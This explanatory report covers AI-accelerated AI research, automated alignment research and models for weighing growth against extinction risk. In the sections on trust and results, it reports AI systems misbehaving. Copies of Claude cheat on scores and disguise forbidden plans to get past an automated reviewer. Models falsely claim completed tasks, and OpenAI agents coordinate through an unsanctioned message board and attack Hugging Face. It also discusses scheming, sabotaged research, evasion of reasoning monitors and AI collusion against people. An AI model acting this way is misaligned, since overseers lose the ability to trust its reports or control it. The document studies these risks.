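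METR's result is an estimate of *T* in the formula for takeoff. A step that used to take a year now takes about six months. If *q* were 1, ten more steps would take five years, which is fast but not an explosion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Estimating *q* requires knowing how the speed-up has changed over time, and the data cover only a short period. When the AI Futures Project added the assumption that AI had been multiplying the pace by only 1.2 in May, its projected dates moved later, because growth since then looked slower than in most of the futures it had kept.

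Outsiders can easily miss an acceleration because companies use models they have not released. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at the public models could conclude that there was one sudden jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic published in December, counts three unreleased models since August. The newest scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

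OpenAI's figures also suggest that progress has sped up. In November the company published results showing how well 13 models predict text from its own code, before the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. That doesn't mean models are becoming useful seven times faster, because the error doesn't measure how well the later training works. The error could also fall because a company used more computing power or better data, with no help from AI researchers.

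In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually assumed. If ideas matter more than the size of the training run, AI that produces ideas could speed up progress a great deal before companies build new data centres. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work.

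METR's own tests suggest that models are still weak at the parts of research that have no clear right answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest version of METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. Under the earlier version, time horizons doubled about every four months. The new version adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

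If the length of tasks a model can complete doubled every four months, it would grow from a day's work to a working year's in about two years and eight months. That progress would be rapid, but its rate would be constant, so it would not by itself be evidence of a takeoff. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons therefore exaggerated how much the models had improved.

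### What could limit self-improvement

AI could do most of the work of AI research and still speed it up only a little, because the remaining work would hold everything else back. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, research would go only five times as fast. The last few percent of the work could therefore matter more than all the rest, which affects forecasts that extrapolate the share of work AI does. Mowshowitz quotes one by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

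Experiments are the most likely obstacle. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, making everything else instantaneous would only double the pace. But if AI also chose experiments well enough to need only half as much computing power, and the waiting fell in proportion, the pace would quadruple. The LessWrong post *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm* treats good judgement about experiments as a multiplier on computing power, and quotes the *AI 2027* forecasters' warning that without it, progress would meet "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks".

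Another obstacle is that some algorithms help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that credited the whole gain to better algorithms would overestimate how fast AI could improve once the supply of chips stopped growing, because some of the gain came from its bigger computers. Davidson thinks the error is probably small, because companies seem to measure algorithmic progress every few months, and computing power does not grow much in that time. He admits he is guessing about how they measure it, and asks them to publish the data.

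METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding is useful because METR saw inside a leading company, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. A year is also a short period, and obstacles that hardly matter when AI doubles the pace could matter a lot when it multiplies the pace by ten.

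Real-world testing and construction limit some kinds of progress much more than others. A company can train and test a new language model without leaving its data centre, whereas a new drug needs trials on patients and a new chip factory takes years to build. AI software could therefore improve very quickly while changing medicine or manufacturing slowly, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Slow change in manufacturing would also delay a takeover like the one in *AI 2027*, in which AI first acquires an industrial base. It would barely delay the network of hijacked computers that Amodei fears, because an AI could build one with software alone.

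## Whether AI can help solve the problems it creates

People who expect AI to help with its own dangers may mean that AI systems can do alignment research, that AI can defend people against careless or malicious uses of AI, or that AI would reduce other threats to humanity, such as pandemics. A person can believe one of these without the others. For instance, an AI that finds flaws in banking software might be useless for aligning a superintelligence.

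The claim that AI could speed up alignment research matters most to the dispute between doomers and centrists. If AI could do decades of alignment work in a year or two, a short timeline to advanced AI would be less alarming.

### The bootstrapping argument

Automated alignment research uses AI systems to study how to make later AI systems safe. Its supporters accept that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's first large effort of this kind and later moved to Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. If people could eventually have solved the problem, a model of the same ability could too, and a company could run thousands of copies of it.

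In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set out such a plan step by step in order to criticise it. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

1. Researchers build a model, Agent 0, that can write tests and run experiments. They confirm that it is not scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of its own.
2. People and many copies of Agent 0 work out how to align a slightly more capable model, Agent 1. They then estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
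3. If the estimate is good enough, the company puts Agent 1 to work, and it joins the research on Agent 2.
4. People repeat the process and hand over more of the work each time, until the agents are better than they are at all of it.

The plan depends on each agent being only a little more capable than the last, so that the earlier agent should be able to solve the new alignment problems its successor raises. The plan also needs many steps to succeed in a row. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of producing an aligned agent, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the chance per step is 99.9%, it is about 98%. These figures assume that nobody can repair a failed step, which may be too pessimistic while the agents are still weak enough for people to retrain.

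### OpenAI's 2023 plan and its successors

OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems and would search them for bad behaviour. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

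OpenAI disbanded the roughly 25-person team in May 2024, within days of both leaders' departures. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that about six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised share. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. According to one of these people, nobody had settled how to count the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years or almost nothing until the fourth year.

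The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it never had the resources to test the whole plan. The team's failure is therefore poor evidence about whether AI can do alignment research, and better evidence that a company may not give safety research the resources it promised.

OpenAI now wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that such a system could do alignment research as well as make AI more capable. OpenAI says that by September 2026 it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company does not expect a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. But he warns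 that alignment may not advance fast enough relative to general intelligence, and OpenAI gives a similar warning.

Anthropic thinks its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including those working on AI, as soon as early 2027. In October 2026, its public safety roadmap had dated goals for security, safeguards and policy but none for alignment. The company had retired its previous alignment goal while it considered which goals would be most effective.

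### Whether people could trust the research

A scheming AI assigned to alignment research could sabotage its experiments or deliberately do poor work. Anthropic considers this worth addressing soon because the models that automate AI research would also take on the first autonomous projects on which safety depends. Using AI for alignment research can look circular, since it needs an aligned AI to work out how to align AI. Supporters reply that the first such AI only has to be safe enough for this job. People can read its work, restrict its access and repeat its experiments, though these measures would not reliably protect against a superintelligence.

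That reply depends on people being able to check the AI that is helping them, and Pachocki reports that one of the main ways of checking is getting worse. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but newer models can do more without writing anything out and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. Pachocki hopes to combine this method with monitors that examine a model's internal workings.

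Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming. Some research tasks have answers that people can verify, such as a proof or a working program. Others require judgement, and human judgement is systematically wrong on some of them. Alignment researchers can't safely run a trial of an AI takeover, so they have to test something else, such as honesty in a staged situation, and then judge what the result implies about a real takeover.

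If developers train an AI to produce research that people approve of, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing. An AI may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model being tested might see. Models already misreport their work. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29% of samples.

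Adding up many good results can also mislead. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is false, that chance is at least 10%. AI researchers that are copies of one model are especially likely to share an assumption, and it may go unnoticed.

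The main reply is that checking is usually easier than producing. A person who could not solve a difficult sudoku can still confirm a solution in a minute. Leike made this principle part of his case for optimism in 2022. But Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that people could not safely check any output powerful enough to save the world.

Carlsmith takes a position between them in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate because people can do little to check it except think about it. But he expects automated experimental work to help a great deal, since AI systems could test and improve the methods for supervising conceptual work.

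Bowkis and colleagues are less reassured by science's record of correcting its mistakes. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and it took decades of experiment and theory to correct them. Fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, correct themselves less well. An AI company that wrongly declared a superintelligence safe might not get the chance to correct the mistake.

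Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard tasks of judgement despite working on them for much of 2025. He thinks researchers can work around the problem, because they have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment, and because AI systems can try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results. A commenter on his essay objects that judgement can't be separated from the rest of research, because an AI writing an ordinary experiment decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, so small errors of judgement could enter at every stage.

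Most individual experiments are probably easier to check than to produce. This is much less clear for the decision that all the experiments together show a model to be safe, and the bootstrapping plan requires that decision at every step.

### What AI researchers have achieved so far

In 2025 AI was mostly an assistant. Leike writes that by the end of that year Claude was writing almost all the code for alignment research at Anthropic and reading most of the transcripts that researchers check for misbehaviour. In an informal poll in late 2025, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. By that estimate, the tools were worth about as much as 11–33% more staff, which is useful but far from decades of work in a year.

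An experiment published in April 2026 gave the AI much more independence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands for people and the strong one for a future AI that is cleverer than they are. The score was

(trained model − weak teacher) / (strong model's best − weak teacher),

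where each term is a model's performance on the task. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%, then a trained model that gets 70% scores 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic then tried the copies' best method, developed on chat tasks, on mathematics and programming, where it scored 0.94 and 0.47. But the second-best method made programming results worse, and the best one gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model.

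Some of the copies also cheated. One ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Anthropic warns that the task was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI on ten alignment problems, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy repeatedly proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received a score for how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method had closed. The best method for each problem closed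 between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

The human baseline was 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours for each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the AI, because the researchers got one attempt and no feedback, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. But the AI's search was cheap, since a copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

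The improvements mostly held up when Chen and colleagues checked the methods on a test that the AI researchers never saw, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An earlier version of the paper had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The present title limits the claim to problems that researchers already know how to measure.

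They also tried something close to one step of the bootstrapping plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, while Anthropic's full alignment training for the released version closed 72%. This is the most encouraging result for the plan, but the comparison probably overstates how well Sonnet did, because Sonnet was working to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. The audit also covered only the ten known problems, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

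Of the 1,601 methods in the main experiment, 39 involved cheating. Most of these resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, so the true number could be higher if the model has trouble recognising its own cheating.

Chen and colleagues found that giving their AI researchers a human idea to start from did not improve the results. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The findings are compatible because the tasks differed. Chen and colleagues gave the AI a set of tests and asked for better scores, while *Aligning Autoresearch* asked AI and people to create new tests. For now, AI is much better at improving a measure of alignment than at deciding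 what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that AI researchers were not good enough at locating cheating within a piece of work.

### When safety research keeps up

The AI systems that speed up alignment research also speed up work on making AI more capable. In interviews cited by Lermen (2026), 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Whether automation helps depends on how much it speeds up each kind of work and how much of each remains to be done.

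Suppose that, without help from AI, researchers would need *A* more years to solve alignment and *C* more years to build superintelligence. AI makes alignment research *a* times as fast and capability research *c* times as fast. Alignment is ready first if

*A*/*a* < *C*/*c*.

Let *A* be 15 years and *C* be 10, so that without AI's help the solution would come five years too late.

| Speed of alignment research | Speed of capability research | Alignment solved in | Superintelligence in | Alignment is |
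|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years late |
| 5 times | 5 times | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year late |
| 3 times | 5 times | 5 years | 2 years | 3 years late |
| 10 times | 5 times | 1.5 years | 2 years | 6 months early |

If capability research goes five times as fast, alignment research has to go more than 7.5 times as fast to be ready in time. Speeding up both equally doesn't change which comes first, but a fivefold speedup shortens the pause alignment would need to catch up from five years to one. Someone who thinks alignment is easier has less reason to worry, because if *A* were 4 years instead of 15, alignment would be ready first even in the third row.

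There are reasons to expect *a* to be smaller than *c*. Researchers can measure at once whether a model has become better at programming. Chen and colleagues' AI researchers could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. The need for human checking also limits how quickly alignment work can be done. In the example, superintelligence arrives in two years, so people have only two years to do their share of the 15 years' work. If that share is more than about 13% of the total, alignment will be late however fast the AI is.

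Companies can also change the ratio deliberately, by giving more of their AI systems' time to safety, as OpenAI promised in 2023, or by delaying the use of new models for capability research. Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to make future models more capable, but would let them use it for alignment research in the meantime. Lifland, who doubts that even a year or two of AI-assisted work would be enough, estimates that the law would add about two months before an AI could fully automate AI research. That would cover only a sixth of the shortfall in the second row.

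Slowing capability research does not automatically free resources for safety. In August 2026 OpenAI put extra security restrictions on a powerful new model, and the computing power its researchers used for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI reports that its researchers now use 3.1 workdays of AI labour for every workday of human labour, but that figure covers all research, so nobody can calculate *a* or *c* from it.

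### AI as a defence against AI

Buterin calls his preference for defensive technology "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". He set it out in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, which distinguishes technologies that make it easier to attack people from those that make it easier to protect them. His examples of protective technologies include vaccines, better air filtering, secure software and tools that help people judge what they read online. He prefers defences that people can use without putting anyone in charge, so d/acc also addresses the e/acc founders' fear of central control.

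General-purpose AI is hard to place in this scheme, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and those who exploit them. Who gets the model first may matter more than what it can do. Anthropic acted on this idea in April 2026, when it held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Through its Project Glasswing programme, the company gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software.

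The evidence about how much this helped is mixed. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It found a jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, so the clearer improvement was in the skill more useful to attackers. Defenders' head start was also short, because in June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

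Anthropic got a stronger result when it tested its own defences. It built an AI system to look for ways past the filters that stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, and compared it with outside experts who had competed for rewards. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human competitions took weeks or months. A company that finds gaps in its filters first can close them, although an attacker with a similar system could search for them too.

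Software may favour defenders unusually strongly in the long run, because a program has a limited number of flaws and a company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Nobody can protect millions of people from a new virus that quickly. AI might design a vaccine in hours, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the virus spread.

Pachocki considers the need for defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects AI agents to be able to break into all but the most secure systems, and thinks people have little time to secure critical systems. But part of the need for defence comes from the race itself, because each company needs a powerful AI to defend against those that other companies are building. If all the companies slowed down, each could manage with a weaker defence. Pachocki himself calls racing ahead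 at all costs absurd.

Buterin is not certain that defensive technology will be enough. In January 2025 he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

### Rival AIs as a check on one another

Supporters of e/acc believe that if many companies and people own powerful AIs, any system that tries to seize control will face others with the ability and a reason to stop it. This is part of Verdon's case for spreading AI widely.

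Rivals often expose each other's wrongdoing, and an AI planning a takeover would have to worry that another might report it. But AIs with different aims could also do better by making a deal. Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight for control of everything, and the fight would destroy a fifth of it. Each could expect an average of 40% from fighting and 50% from agreeing to split everything equally. Neither has a reason to include people in the agreement unless it cares about them or they can offer it something. In the eighteenth century, the rival powers Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance of power among themselves by dividing up Poland.

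OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board before and during the Hugging Face break-in, which shows that AI systems can coordinate without anyone intending it. Those agents came from one company and had similar tasks, so they are weak evidence of how rivals would behave. But many supposed rivals could run on the same few models and so make the same mistakes. Ten AI guards that each miss one plot in ten provide excellent protection if their mistakes are independent, but little more than one guard would if they all miss the same plots.

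Competition between AIs is more likely to work as a safeguard while people still control them. A company can use another company's model to monitor its own, and reward the monitoring model for finding misbehaviour. Once the AIs no longer need people, a balance of power among them would protect people only by luck or goodwill.

### Whether AI would lower other risks

The broadest claim is that AI could remove other existential dangers. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the order in which technologies arrive matters. An aligned superintelligence could protect people from engineered diseases and other dangerous inventions, but those inventions would not protect people from a misaligned superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first, humanity might have to survive only one great danger instead of several.

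Most of AI's expected benefits are irrelevant to this argument. A cure for cancer would save millions of lives a year, but cancer doesn't threaten humanity's survival. Relevant benefits include early detection of new diseases and better ways to prevent nuclear war. AI could also make some of these dangers worse, and Pachocki lists engineered pathogens among the risks it may bring.

Suppose humanity has a probability *b* of an existential catastrophe this century from causes other than AI, and that advanced AI would remove a share *f* of that risk while adding a risk *r* of its own. When the risks are fairly small, AI makes humanity safer overall if

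*r* < *f* × *b*.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and the risk from AI at one in ten. That leaves about 7% for everything else. If AI halved this other risk, it would make people safer only if it added less than about 3.5 percentage points of risk itself. If it removed all the other risk, the limit would be about 7 points, which is still below Ord's estimate for AI and most centrists' estimates. These numbers are guesses, and somebody who thinks a pandemic or nuclear war is much more likely to end civilisation could conclude that AI would reduce the total risk. Somebody who puts the risk from AI near zero, as Andreessen does, needs only a small benefit to reach the same conclusion.

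The more practical comparison is between having advanced AI sooner and having it later, since few people are choosing between advanced AI and none at all. A 7% risk per century from other causes is about 0.07% a year. Even if advanced AI would remove all of that risk, delaying it by a year would add at most about 0.07 percentage points. If a year of safety work lowered the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9%, the delay would be worth it on these grounds.

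The case for speed also requires that only the most dangerous AI can reduce the other dangers people face. Researchers could use narrower systems to design vaccines or detect outbreaks without building a superintelligence, and much of what Buterin wants to accelerate is of this kind. An accelerationist has to show that such systems would be too weak or too slow, and that the other dangers are too urgent to wait for safer versions of the stronger systems.

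## Why similar estimates lead to different policies

Two people who agree that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone can still disagree about whether to build it. One may expect success to bring a richer version of today's world, while the other may expect it to end ageing. They may also disagree about what people would lose by waiting, and about whether people not yet born count. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Adam Kaufman observed that some people would happily take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of aligned superintelligence, while others would refuse a 10% chance of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia.

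Physicists have set much stricter limits on other dangers. Ronak Mehta (2025), in *Ronak_Mehta's Shortform*, writes that Arthur Compton reportedly wanted work on the atomic bomb to continue only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million. When people feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, physicists reassured them with an upper limit of one in 50 million. Adrian Kent objected that even this amounted to 120 expected deaths. But the only expected benefit of a collider is knowledge, so its limit does not automatically apply to a technology that might cure most diseases.

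### Trading growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones tried to work out how much risk the benefits could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society has to decide how long to run it. Another year is worth the risk as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. At first, then, the risk costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and the growth adds 10%, so society should run the AI.

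As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and *v* rises. Society should stop running the AI when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on what economists call risk aversion, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, no amount of wealth can raise well-being above a certain limit. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

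Jones made up the 1% risk as an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 2% a year, the risk would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while the growth would still add only 10%, so society should never switch the AI on.

In a second version of the model, all the risk comes at the moment society adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and AI halves the death rate |
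|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes the answer, because people are already fairly close to the upper limit of well-being. Longer lives change it a great deal, because halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, and that gain does not shrink as people get richer. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% and a *γ* of 2 should therefore refuse AI that only makes people rich but accept AI that also doubles their lifespans.

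In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use a similar model and reach a far stricter limit. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, that people discount the future by 3% a year, and that *γ* is 1.5. Society should then build the AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. The limit rises to 45% if *γ* is 1 and falls to about one in 87,000 if *γ* is 2.

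Most of the difference from Jones comes from how they value life. Their main case implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. If they used Jones's value and changed nothing else, their limit of 0.28% would rise to about 16%. Neither figure is suitable as a safety standard.

Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the world spends too little on AI safety is much firmer, because a person could doubt nearly every assumption in their model and still reach it. Even with *γ* at 1, they calculate that society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure would still be about 80%. Both numbers depend on AI making people enormously richer, but actual spending on AI safety is a tiny fraction of 1% of consumption.

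### How long to wait

Jones compares using AI with not using it and acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden added the option of waiting in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an extension of Jones's paper. After correcting an error in his code, Houlden found that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes waiting the main question. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and prefers that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400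 years. Launching it at once, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, would raise their life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be one in three.

The 97% figure comes from a comparison with never building superintelligence. By that measure, a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life is slightly better than a certain 40 years, though few people would choose it. Bostrom's later calculations account for this reluctance to gamble and for safety research that lowers the risk over time. In these calculations, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety research goes very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also if the research goes very slowly, because waiting barely lowers the risk.

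Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore often recommends reaching AGI quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This policy requires the system to be harmless while researchers study it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a company cannot assume that a model is safe just because it is unreleased.

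A simpler calculation shows how much depends on whose survival counts. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Let *r* be the present risk from launching, and *m* the yearly chance of death, or of extinction, from causes that a successful AI would remove. Waiting another year is worthwhile roughly as long as

0.1 × *r* > *m* × (1 − *r*),

so the wait should end when *r* falls to *m* / (*m* + 0.1). The first row of the table uses the yearly extinction risk assumed in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that also assumes the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year.

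| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk without AI | Launch when the AI risk falls to | Wait, if it is 20% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 1% | Nearly 30 years |
| Everyone now alive, at today's death rate | 0.76% | 7% | About 10 years |
| Everyone now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 20% | None |
| One old person with a 5% chance of dying each year | 5% | 33% | None |

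Four people could agree that the risk is 20% and agree on how fast it is falling, but still disagree by decades about when to launch.

The second and third rows differ because Bostrom assumes that deaths are spread evenly, with one in 40 people dying each year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 0.76% of the population a year, and most people now alive will die decades from now. For a wait of a few years, his assumption makes the loss from delay look more than three times as large as it is.

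### Future generations and consent

Bostrom leaves out everyone who has not been born. In the discussion under Grace's post, Logan Riggs similarly reasoned that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about one percentage point, since about 1% of people die each year. Michael Dickens replied that this holds only for someone who does not care at all about future people. Matthew Barnett, who leans towards accelerationism, answered that future people are only potential, because whether they exist depends on present choices. He added that he does not particularly favour humans over AIs so far as he cares about the distant future.

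In Jones's model, if AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people give future generations more weight. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because the many people born later would live longer too. This result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. Future generations could also get longer lives from a safer AI built a century later. If humanity might otherwise last a million years, a century's delay would use up one ten-thousandth of that time, so even a small reduction in the risk would justify waiting.

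Jones adds that in his model, the certain death of a tenth of humanity is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and he notes that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

Unlike a heart patient choosing surgery, whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Bostrom himself says that people who are old, ill or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. *the perpetual technological cage*, a post by someone who signed a public statement against superintelligence, objects that everyone would share the risk but not the benefits. The statement calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political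 leaders and company heads to make the decision, and suspect that such people are unusually willing to take risks.

The need for consent is a good reason to let governments answerable to the public, rather than companies, decide whether to delay AI. It does not by itself justify a delay, because people who die during one have not consented to it either.

One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *optimal timing for superintelligence* expected accelerationists to quote the paper in support of their position, though the critic thought it had "close to zero relevance for policy". Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he does not endorse the narrow view he analysed, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. By Bostrom's reasoning, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, should be more impatient for superintelligence than most people. But in *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls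 accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### Accelerationists who accept the risk

Some people want AI development to go faster even though they think the danger is real. Their position does not depend on e/acc's belief that intelligence should spread whether or not humans survive. Barnett asks how bad it would be if slowing AI delayed medicines that would have saved people's ageing parents and billions of others. He says people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about policy because they weigh that loss differently.

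*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026), argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that now may be humanity's best chance to build it. Progress in AI depends on better chips and rising investment. Chips improve over the long run, but investment depends on momentum and volatile markets. A pause would probably scare investors away, and getting them back would be hard.

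Yudkowsky was once an accelerationist himself, and he and Soares also think it would be a tragedy if nobody ever built superintelligence. They reply, as Yudkowsky puts it in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, that the choice is between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly, rather than between now and never.

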